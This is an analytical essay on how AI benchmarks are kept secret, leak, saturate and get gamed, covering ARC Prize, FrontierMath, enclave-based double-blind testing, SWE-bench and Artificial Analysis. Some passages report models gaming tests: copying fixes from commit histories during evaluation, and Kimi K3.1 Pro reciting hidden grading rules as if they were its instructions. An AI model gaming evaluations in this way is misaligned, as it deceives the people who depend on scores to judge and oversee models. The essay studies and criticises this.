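ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The extra 20 tasks per set reduce the typical chance error only from 5 points to 4.6. The use of new tasks mattered more, because no earlier score had revealed anything about them. The organizers also matched the benchmark's different sets more closely in difficulty, which makes it easier to compare a system's scores across sets.

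ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the benchmark, divides its tasks into sets with different levels of access. Anyone can download the public tasks. Scores on the private tasks, which only a few trusted parties can access, decide the foundation's annual Kaggle competition. Entrants must hand over their programs, which run without an internet connection. Closed models can't enter under these rules, so the foundation tests commercial models on a separate set. It calls this set "semi-private" because the tasks are sent to outside companies' servers, and it accepts that some may leak over time.

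ARC Prize's main protection is a contract that requires every company whose model it tests to keep no record of the tasks, known as zero data retention. It turns off web search during tests, because a model that looked something up could send part of a task to another website. It also chooses which models to test, and tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they improve a model. Commercial providers must earn more than $10 million a month from their models, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than benchmarks. ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year, so that a leak from an old version matters less.

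ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models should do better on the public tasks, which developers can study, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models can solve nearly everything in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of interactive games, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead.

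The foundation applies a related rule to independent developers who ask it to verify a score. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the result only if the public and semi-private scores differ by at most 3 percentage points. This is strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system truly solves half the tasks in both sets, its two scores will typically differ by about 6.5 points by chance, and an honest entry would pass only a little more than a third of the time. Matching the sets task by task for difficulty would reduce this noise, but the rule probably still excludes some honest entries. The limits are looser for ARC-AGI-1 (10 points) and ARC-AGI-3 (15 points).

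### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The zero-retention rule conflicted with Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which required all users to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize said it would publish scores if it found a way to test the model without handing over the questions.

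ARC Prize could not check what happened to prompts during the 30 days Anthropic kept them, though a company can keep prompts without training on them and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted the puzzles. If ARC Prize had made an exception for one company, it would have struggled to hold the others to the rule. Because it refused, nobody had a verified ARC-AGI score for one of the strongest models on the market when customers were first deciding whether to use it.

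ARC Prize did eventually test the model, and its *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, without explaining how the two organizations settled the matter. The foundation's policy still requires zero retention from every provider, so the most likely explanation is that Anthropic exempted the tests from its 30-day rule. Fable 5 has no score on ARC-AGI-3, but neither do several other leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Any wider obstacle to testing Anthropic's models was gone by July 24, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores for a later model on all three versions.

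Fable 5 also showed that evaluators testing through an API may not know which model is answering. Anthropic screened each prompt with programs called classifiers, and Fable 5 never received prompts that appeared to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. Anthropic's own apps passed such prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. Through the API, the classifiers refused these prompts, and evaluators could choose whether to retry them on the older model.

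The choice made a large difference on some tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 percent, in second place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent and the model came 94th. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 itself can do. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, since the evaluator still needs some proof of which system produced the answers.

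### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

ARC Prize was trying to keep its questions from the companies it tested, whereas OpenAI, one of those companies, had paid for the questions in FrontierMath. The research organization Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write these difficult problems for testing a new generation of models. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent.

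Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that the public later learned OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the o3 announcement. OpenAI had also promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally.

Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the FrontierMath problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so it could check OpenAI's results independently, though OpenAI would still receive the questions.

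This protects against a model that has memorized solutions, but less well against a developer who wants to cheat, because a company with OpenAI's resources could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. The check is also imprecise. If a model's true success rate on such problems is 25%, chance will typically shift its score by about 6 points on 50 held-back problems and by a little under 3 on 250 others. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before an evaluator could be reasonably sure that luck was not the cause. The check would therefore usually have missed a 10-point gain from training on the available solutions.

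Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation," which is too strong. They give no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a score on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have would still be informative. Their criticism of the original announcement is better. Readers saw an impressive score on what seemed to be an independent test, while OpenAI's funding of the test was concealed from them. They also did not know that OpenAI could read much of the test, though the questions should have been hidden from the company.

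ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies, but it lists every donor publicly and gives none of them access to the hidden tasks or any say over when it publishes. Staff and board members with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about testing that company's models. The foundation must publish its results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Outsiders still have to trust that it follows these rules, but they know what the rules are, whereas with FrontierMath they did not know that the benchmark had a relationship with a developer.

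### The double-blind test of Gemini

All these arrangements depend on trusting a promise, either from the company that receives the questions or from the evaluator that receives the model. A pilot that Google announced on August 27, 2026 replaced some of that trust with secure hardware. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as double-blind because the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

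Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive member of the Gemini family. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent auditing of AI, first tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the nonprofit's PySyft software coordinated the work. OpenMined builds tools for analysing data without disclosing it.

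The tests ran inside enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer whose contents the hardware protects even from the people who operate the machine. The important feature is remote attestation, which lets someone far away check what is running inside. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for verifiable safety tests, explains the general mechanism. Combined with OpenMined's account of the pilot, it gives the following sequence:

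1. The model's owner and the evaluator submit their confidential files and code through PySyft, and approve what is going to run.
2. The cloud provider starts an enclave that contains the approved software.
3. The secure chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware and software that it has loaded. It signs this with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it can safely let the enclave use its files, which are the weights on one side and the prompts on the other.
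5. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave. Google sees neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluator never sees the weights.

The fingerprint makes a promise unnecessary. If Google had added code that saved the prompts, the software's fingerprint would have changed, and the evaluator could have refused to send them. An evaluator who tried to slip in code that copied the weights would face the same obstacle.

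Neither Google's announcement nor OpenMined's gives the model's scores. The pilot mainly tested whether the procedure would work with material that both sides wanted to protect. Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had tried PySyft together in 2024, but with GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions. OpenMined says that the trial gave useful feedback on security and ease of use but did not use enclaves to protect anything confidential. The 2026 tests did, which is progress, though they involved only one small model.

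Several things remain unproved, including how well the hardware would resist a determined attack. *Attestable Audits* lists known weaknesses of secure enclaves, including side channels, which are clues such as timing that let an observer infer what a program is doing. Other attacks interfere with the hardware directly or trick it into confusing one part of its memory with another. Attestation lets evaluators refuse to use a version they know to be vulnerable, but it cannot help with a weakness that nobody has reported yet. The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the prompts controlled the building and the machines. Attacks on hardware are easiest to carry out with that kind of access.

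Attestation also does not show by itself that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A fingerprint can prove that a particular file was loaded, but somebody still has to compare that file with the one behind the commercial service. Even if the files match, the service may include other parts, such as the classifiers in front of Fable 5. An evaluator who wants to know what users will experience would have to put the whole service in the enclave.

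It is also unclear how much contamination the method would prevent. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and systems that keep no logs "have long kept external test prompts confidential." If that is right, earlier scores on well-protected tests were already sound, and the enclave mainly gives outsiders a reason to believe them. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare scores on two similar sets of secret questions over several model generations, sending one set through an ordinary API and the other only to enclaves. If scores rose faster on the API set, that would suggest questions had been leaking through the API.

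In June 2026, an enclave would have let Anthropic keep its 30-day rule for customers and test Fable 5 for ARC Prize without either organization being able to copy the other's files. AI agents will be harder to test this way because they may need to browse the internet or use outside software for hours, and questions could leak through any of those connections. Even a perfect enclave would not stop information from leaking through repeated scores, so the evaluator would still have to limit the number of tests or replace the questions.

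### Private questions with a public design

An enclave can keep a benchmark's questions secret, but it doesn't show whether the questions are good. Truong and colleagues try to address this by keeping the benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into a score. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

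The argument for private content is mostly about contamination. One piece of evidence is an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, apparently because the older problems were in its training data. The argument also relies on a theoretical result by Braverman and Garg (2020) about classifiers that people can manipulate with some effort. They found that the best balance between the classifier's accuracy and the effort people waste on manipulating it requires some randomness in the classifier. A benchmark that draws on hidden, changing questions has this kind of randomness, because the same model could get a different score if it took the test twice.

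But hiding the questions once is not enough. Truong and colleagues recommend that organizers regularly replace them, generate new ones, or limit how often any developer's models take the test. The data company Scale AI goes further on SEAL, its set of private leaderboards, by blocking models that may already have received the prompts through an API.

The argument for a public design is that a secret test can easily measure the wrong thing. A benchmark presented as a test of general intelligence might consist mostly of programming questions, and outsiders who knew nothing about its design couldn't tell. This worry is realistic, given a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), which Branford and Kraft cite. More than half of the benchmarks relied on a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument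 or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

One objection to publishing only a test's design is that it describes what the questions are supposed to be like, while errors and biases are in the questions themselves. Branford and Kraft mention a study by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), who examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several asked disproportionately about men and Western places. This bias would have been much harder to find if the researchers had been unable to read the questions and had seen only a design document promising a broad test of general knowledge.

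ARC-AGI-1 is a small example of the same difficulty. ARC Prize lists ten models released since June 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that all scored exactly 98.5 percent. The missing 1.5 points may come from an especially hard puzzle, or from one that contains a mistake or has two reasonable answers. Researchers could settle this in minutes if they could see the task, but it is semi-private, so they have to leave the question to ARC Prize.

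Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private questions prevent outsiders from reproducing a result or studying a model's mistakes. Some people therefore prefer to publish everything and keep adding new questions to deal with contamination. Stanford University's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring software, but withholds some medical questions to protect patients. This lets outsiders find mistakes in the benchmark, though it also lets developers train on the published questions.

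Independent reviewers can make up for some of the lost scrutiny. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its scoring methods, security and publication rules. They do not check individual results, and they will miss things that thousands of users might notice. An organizer could also let a larger group inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish questions after retiring them. Later publication would reveal mistakes only after people had used the scores, but it would still show how careful the organizer had been.

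Truong and colleagues also count the scoring rule as part of the private content, which seems harder to justify for most benchmarks. Readers need to know how a score was calculated to understand what it means. NIST publishes the error rates it uses to judge face recognition, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software. Both keep the test data hidden, which provides most of the protection against contamination.

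Publishing a test's design has a drawback, because developers learn what to practise. They may never see the hidden questions, but they can write thousands of similar ones. The pupils Koretz and Linn studied likewise did better on the format they knew.

ARC-AGI-3 may have had this problem. The model starts each game without instructions and has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1 percent for the leading models on the semi-private games in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on July 24. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. It suggested that the company might have trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring and planning, without having access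 to the hidden games.

Some evidence supports this. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder describes this as a statistical tie with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Opus 5 had become much better at learning unfamiliar games, it would probably have stood out on both tests. But this is only one comparison, and the two sets of games may call for different skills.

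Practising on similar games is also less objectionable than memorizing answers. A model that has learned to explore, test ideas and recover from mistakes in thousands of games has learned something useful. ARC Prize's hidden games show that it can apply those skills to games it has not seen, but not how far the skills extend to other kinds of problems. Measuring that would require a test with a new format as well as new questions, and a format does not stay new for long. ARC Prize plans to release a new version about once a year, but the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 99.95 percent between May and early September 2026.

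## The retirement of SWE-bench Verified and the move to private tests

ARC Prize hid its tasks from the start, but most AI benchmarks began as files that anyone could download. Their users eventually have to decide what to do when the scores are no longer informative. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of AI programming, and asked other developers to stop too.

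### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that programmers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before programmers resolved the issue, and has to change the code. Two groups of tests then run on the result. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and should pass if the change works. Tests in the second group passed on the old code and should still pass unless the change broke something else. The model can't see any of the tests, and it gets credit for a problem only if they all pass. Its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

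The projects' own programmers had written the tests to check one particular solution, so the tests sometimes rejected other correct ones. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and in August 2024 published a filtered set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The human solutions and the tests were public. A model was not supposed to see them during the evaluation, but its developer could easily have trained it on them by accident.

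### Faulty tests and remembered solutions

In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description left out. For example, a model could pass one problem's tests only if it named a new function `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three. The other seven had various other faults.

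Those 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 83.6 percent, and the best had already reached 80.9. OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the real limit was probably a little higher. Either way, a gain of two or three points near the top was weak evidence of better programming ability.

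Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the problem included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A human programmer might legitimately know that too, but here it gave the model a requirement that was supposed to be hidden in the tests.

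OpenAI then looked for memorized solutions more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each problem, and 15 turns of conversation to get three other models to reproduce those details. All three had memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that the human programmer had added to fix a login bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a description and the exact fix when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5 could have accidentally revealed the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this.

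The examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming is reasonable for the last few points, but it does not imply that the earlier, much larger gains came from memorization.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

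OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built in much the same way. Scale AI had also drawn tasks from private code, but OpenAI reported results on the public part and recommended it. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The center adopted the public part for its dashboard of AI progress. When OpenAI repeated its search for memorized solutions on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

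OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had by then risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. A review by human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent.

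The score of 80.3 percent looks too high given those figures. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The agents put 4.1 percent of the benchmark in that group, and the engineers put 9.4 percent. Another 23 to 25 percent of tasks have faults that should mostly make them harder to pass. A model that failed all of those would score at most 75 to 77 percent, so the best model must have passed some tasks with unstated requirements. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or seen the answers.

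Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had caught models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Models could do this without having seen the solutions in training, because the histories were available to them during the test.

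Scores on SWE-bench Verified were still being published after OpenAI's announcement in February. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, found that Anthropic reported results on both Verified and Pro when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorized. OpenAI included a Pro score with a similar warning when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

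AI companies also began to publish scores on tests that nobody else could see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for rival models and did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, promoted a new model with scores on its own CursorBench. This kind of secrecy is poorly suited to preventing gaming, because the company with the most to gain from a high score can still see the test.

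Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the results of any review, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a separate score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. If it had, other developers could have dropped the 82 faulty problems from SWE-bench Verified and compared models on the remaining 418. This would have fixed the faults the audit found, though not the contamination, without requiring everyone to move to a new test that turned out to have the same faults.

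### Whether retirement removes the pressure

A year earlier, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had closed an entire ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It had opened in the summer of 2023. It quickly became the standard way to compare open models, according to *Benchmarks 201*, Latent Space's interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier. Hugging Face says it evaluated more than 11,000 models there.

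Scores soon levelled off. In June 2024 the maintainers replaced the tests with six others, which were meant to be more difficult and harder to game, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The leaderboard also took a lot of work to run. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how, in February 2025, Hugging Face had to rescore 3,751 submissions because its software had been rejecting correct mathematical answers written in an unexpected format. The correction moved some models by more than 200 places. The leaderboard closed the following month, probably for much the same reason as the 2024 overhaul: models were changing faster than the tests. The research institute Ai2 archived its own leaderboards that May, keeping past results on display but accepting no new ones.

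This kind of permanent freeze affects people differently from OpenAI's decision. Hugging Face had been scoring anyone's model for free, so closing the ranking removed a service as well as a target. One user complained on Hugging Face that small developers could no longer compare their models with official figures. OpenAI only stopped publishing its SWE-bench Verified scores. Anyone can still run the benchmark, and OpenAI can keep using it privately.

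Companies still wanted high scores after both decisions, to show customers and investors that a new model is better than the last one. The pressure to score well would therefore probably move to whichever test people look at next. The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro seems consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because models were also getting better at programming. The rise also took eight months, while OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than five, so part of the rise came before the recommendation.

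Terminal-Bench is a more telling case. Its tasks require an AI agent to do technical work by typing commands, and some of the grading rules are in tests that the agent isn't supposed to see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a report by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23.3 percent of its attempts, the model stated hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions, and it kept following them after the researchers edited the task to say the opposite. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. In a replication, the newer model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on one. When asked to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task didn't mention any.

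In October 2026, the same model scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's index, at 67 percent, but finished 12 points behind the leader overall, so its lead on that test is hard to trust.

Tests with slightly altered tasks also suggest that models remember public benchmarks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another public benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8 percent of the originals and 68.0 percent of the altered versions. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

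### The private share of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into the Intelligence Index, a single score that many people use to compare models. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private tests in the index from 20 to 40 percent to make the results harder for laboratories to game. The private tests were AA-Briefcase (long office projects), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), and CritPt (research problems in physics). The company also removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated.

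The next version raised the share to 45 percent when Artificial Analysis replaced a public test with 657 unpublished tasks in business software, which it ran with the software company Zapier. On October 27, version 5 raised the share to 60 percent, mostly by adding FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from Cognition, which makes AI programming agents. FrontierCode grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it, which is close to the standard METR used. The index no longer includes any version of SWE-bench.

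Artificial Analysis counts a test as private even if it withholds only the answers and not the questions, as it did for CritPt in September. This protects a test less than withholding the questions, and it is the protection Epoch AI had for part of FrontierMath. Even when the questions are secret, testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer.

In version 5, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer gives away the weights, was 12 points behind the overall leader, compared with 3 points in the previous version. (The version 5 model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights.) Artificial Analysis reports that the gap was widest on two public tests: HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks. Kimi scored 31 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight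 of 10 percent, and 25 points below it on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15 percent. Together these differences account for about 7 of the 12 points, so the wider gap is weaker evidence than it seemed that private tests were exposing inflated scores.

Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had had less reason to prepare for it, and its novelty may have mattered more than secrecy. That explanation fits HLE-Diamond less well, because it is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was already in the index. The private tests give some support to the idea that open-weight models had inflated scores elsewhere. The best open-weight model came 18 points behind the leader on FrontierCode, whereas Kimi led the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, the two tests involve different kinds of programming, and a model can really be better at one than the other.

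Private tests also tend to be small, because experts have to write new tasks and replace them when they leak. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and the version of CritPt in the index has 40. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone could typically move a score by up to 4 points on FrontierCode and 7 on CritPt. The top two models on CritPt scored 72 and 69 percent, so they are effectively tied.

Replacing tests also means that scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had delayed updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. With version 5, it introduced a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one scale.

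### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If hiding a test prevents gaming, we might expect private benchmarks to stay useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in 60 language-model benchmarks. It measured saturation by whether the best five models' scores were too close to tell apart.

Suppose the top model's score is *s*₁, the fifth model's is *s*₅, and the benchmark has *n* questions. The index first estimates how far apart the two scores could be by chance:

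SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

It then compares the actual gap with this figure:

saturation = e^(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above. A benchmark with 400 questions and scores of 90 and 86 percent has an SE of about 10 points and an index of 0.86, so it is highly saturated.

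The formula divides by √*n*, where an ordinary standard error would divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes small gaps look much less meaningful than they are. In the same example, the ordinary calculation gives an SE of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05, which counts as low saturation. Switching to the ordinary formula left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of them stayed in the same category out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

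Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was modest and not statistically significant by itself. In a model that included all the factors, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because having more questions lowers the index even when the scores are the same.

Akhtar and colleagues found that public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. On this basis, they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster, and advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a simple count of saturated benchmarks could hardly have shown that privacy helps, even if it does. The best possible result for secrecy would have been that none of the four were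 highly saturated. If privacy made no difference and about half of all benchmarks were highly saturated, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of that result.

Saturation is also an indirect measure of gaming. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is sound and the best models have mastered the skill, their scores should converge near the top. Hiding the questions cannot prevent this convergence, nor should it. The saturation index can also be high when the top models are all equally bad, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

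Hidden tests can also saturate. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure, but the leading models have since tied on the semi-private tasks of its first version. Leaked tasks, practice on similar puzzles and better reasoning would all produce that result, and the saturation index cannot show which of these caused it.

### Whether contamination changes the ranking

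A more direct way to judge the value of keeping test questions private is to measure how much harm comes from publishing them. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about this. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' answers to the original questions in four public benchmarks with their answers to reworded versions. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorized the original wording should do worse on the reworded questions.

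Rewording can make a question harder for every model, so they compared each model's drop in score with that of a clean reference model. They also tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. After the correction for difficulty, models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no advantage.

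The rewording barely changed the ranking of 47 publicly released models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, deliberately contaminated models fell by as many as 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the method could detect a serious distortion. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed a clear advantage that other models did not share. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's gain of about 16 points on GSM8K.

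These results are reassuring about ordinary carelessness, but they have limits. The models are old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and range from very weak to fairly strong. When abilities differ that much, a few points of inflation from contamination will not change the order, but customers usually want to compare four or five models with nearly equal scores. The method also cannot detect inflation that all the models share, so the claim in the first half of the paper's title rests on earlier research. It also misses contamination from training on reworded questions. Models trained that way appeared less contaminated than clean models, and Xiao and Cheng detected them only by using entirely new questions.

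*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found much more uneven contamination in four recent base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. If it then produced another complete test question with its answer, they counted that question as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1 percent of GSM8K, 85.4 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 96.3 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 percent, none and 9.1 percent of the same three benchmarks, respectively.

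To measure the effect of the leaks, the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

That reversal exaggerates the effect, because a model loses credit for leaked questions even if it could have answered them anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 percent, but only 19.9 percent of the questions were still eligible for credit, and it answered about 86 percent of those correctly. On OpenBookQA, it answered about 97 percent of the eligible questions correctly, compared with 98.6 percent overall. These figures suggest that the leaks raised ERNIE's score by much less than 16.6 points. They may understate the gain, however, since the model could have trained on questions that it did not recite.

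The two studies are compatible. Xiao and Cheng's simulation suggests that some models need an advantage of about 16 points over others before a ranking changes much, and few of the older models came close to that. ERNIE and DeepSeek differ greatly in how much of the tests they can reproduce, so their ranking is at greater risk, but nobody has properly measured the resulting advantage. Measuring it would require new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

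In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a private set of more than a thousand new school mathematics problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models scored clearly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though the strongest models of the time lost little. Comparing scores on a public test and a private copy gives better evidence about gaming than the saturation of either test alone, because a general improvement in mathematics should raise both scores. Artificial Analysis could now make a similar comparison with AA-Omniscience, since it has published a sample of questions that it calibrated to give the same results as the private set. A future model that does much better on the sample than on the private set has probably been trained on the sample.

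## Private scores for developers on Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. Its users write the questions, so nobody has to write and replace private tests. It became the best-known public ranking of language models, and later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Nobody can know what users will ask next, but a developer can get private scores for several unreleased models and then release only the one that did best.

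### How votes become ratings

A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the models were still anonymous.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating and picks the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. On Arena's scale, a model with rating *A* beats a model with rating *B* with probability

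1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64 percent of the time, and one with a 15-point lead wins 52 percent. Differences near the top are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 56 points.

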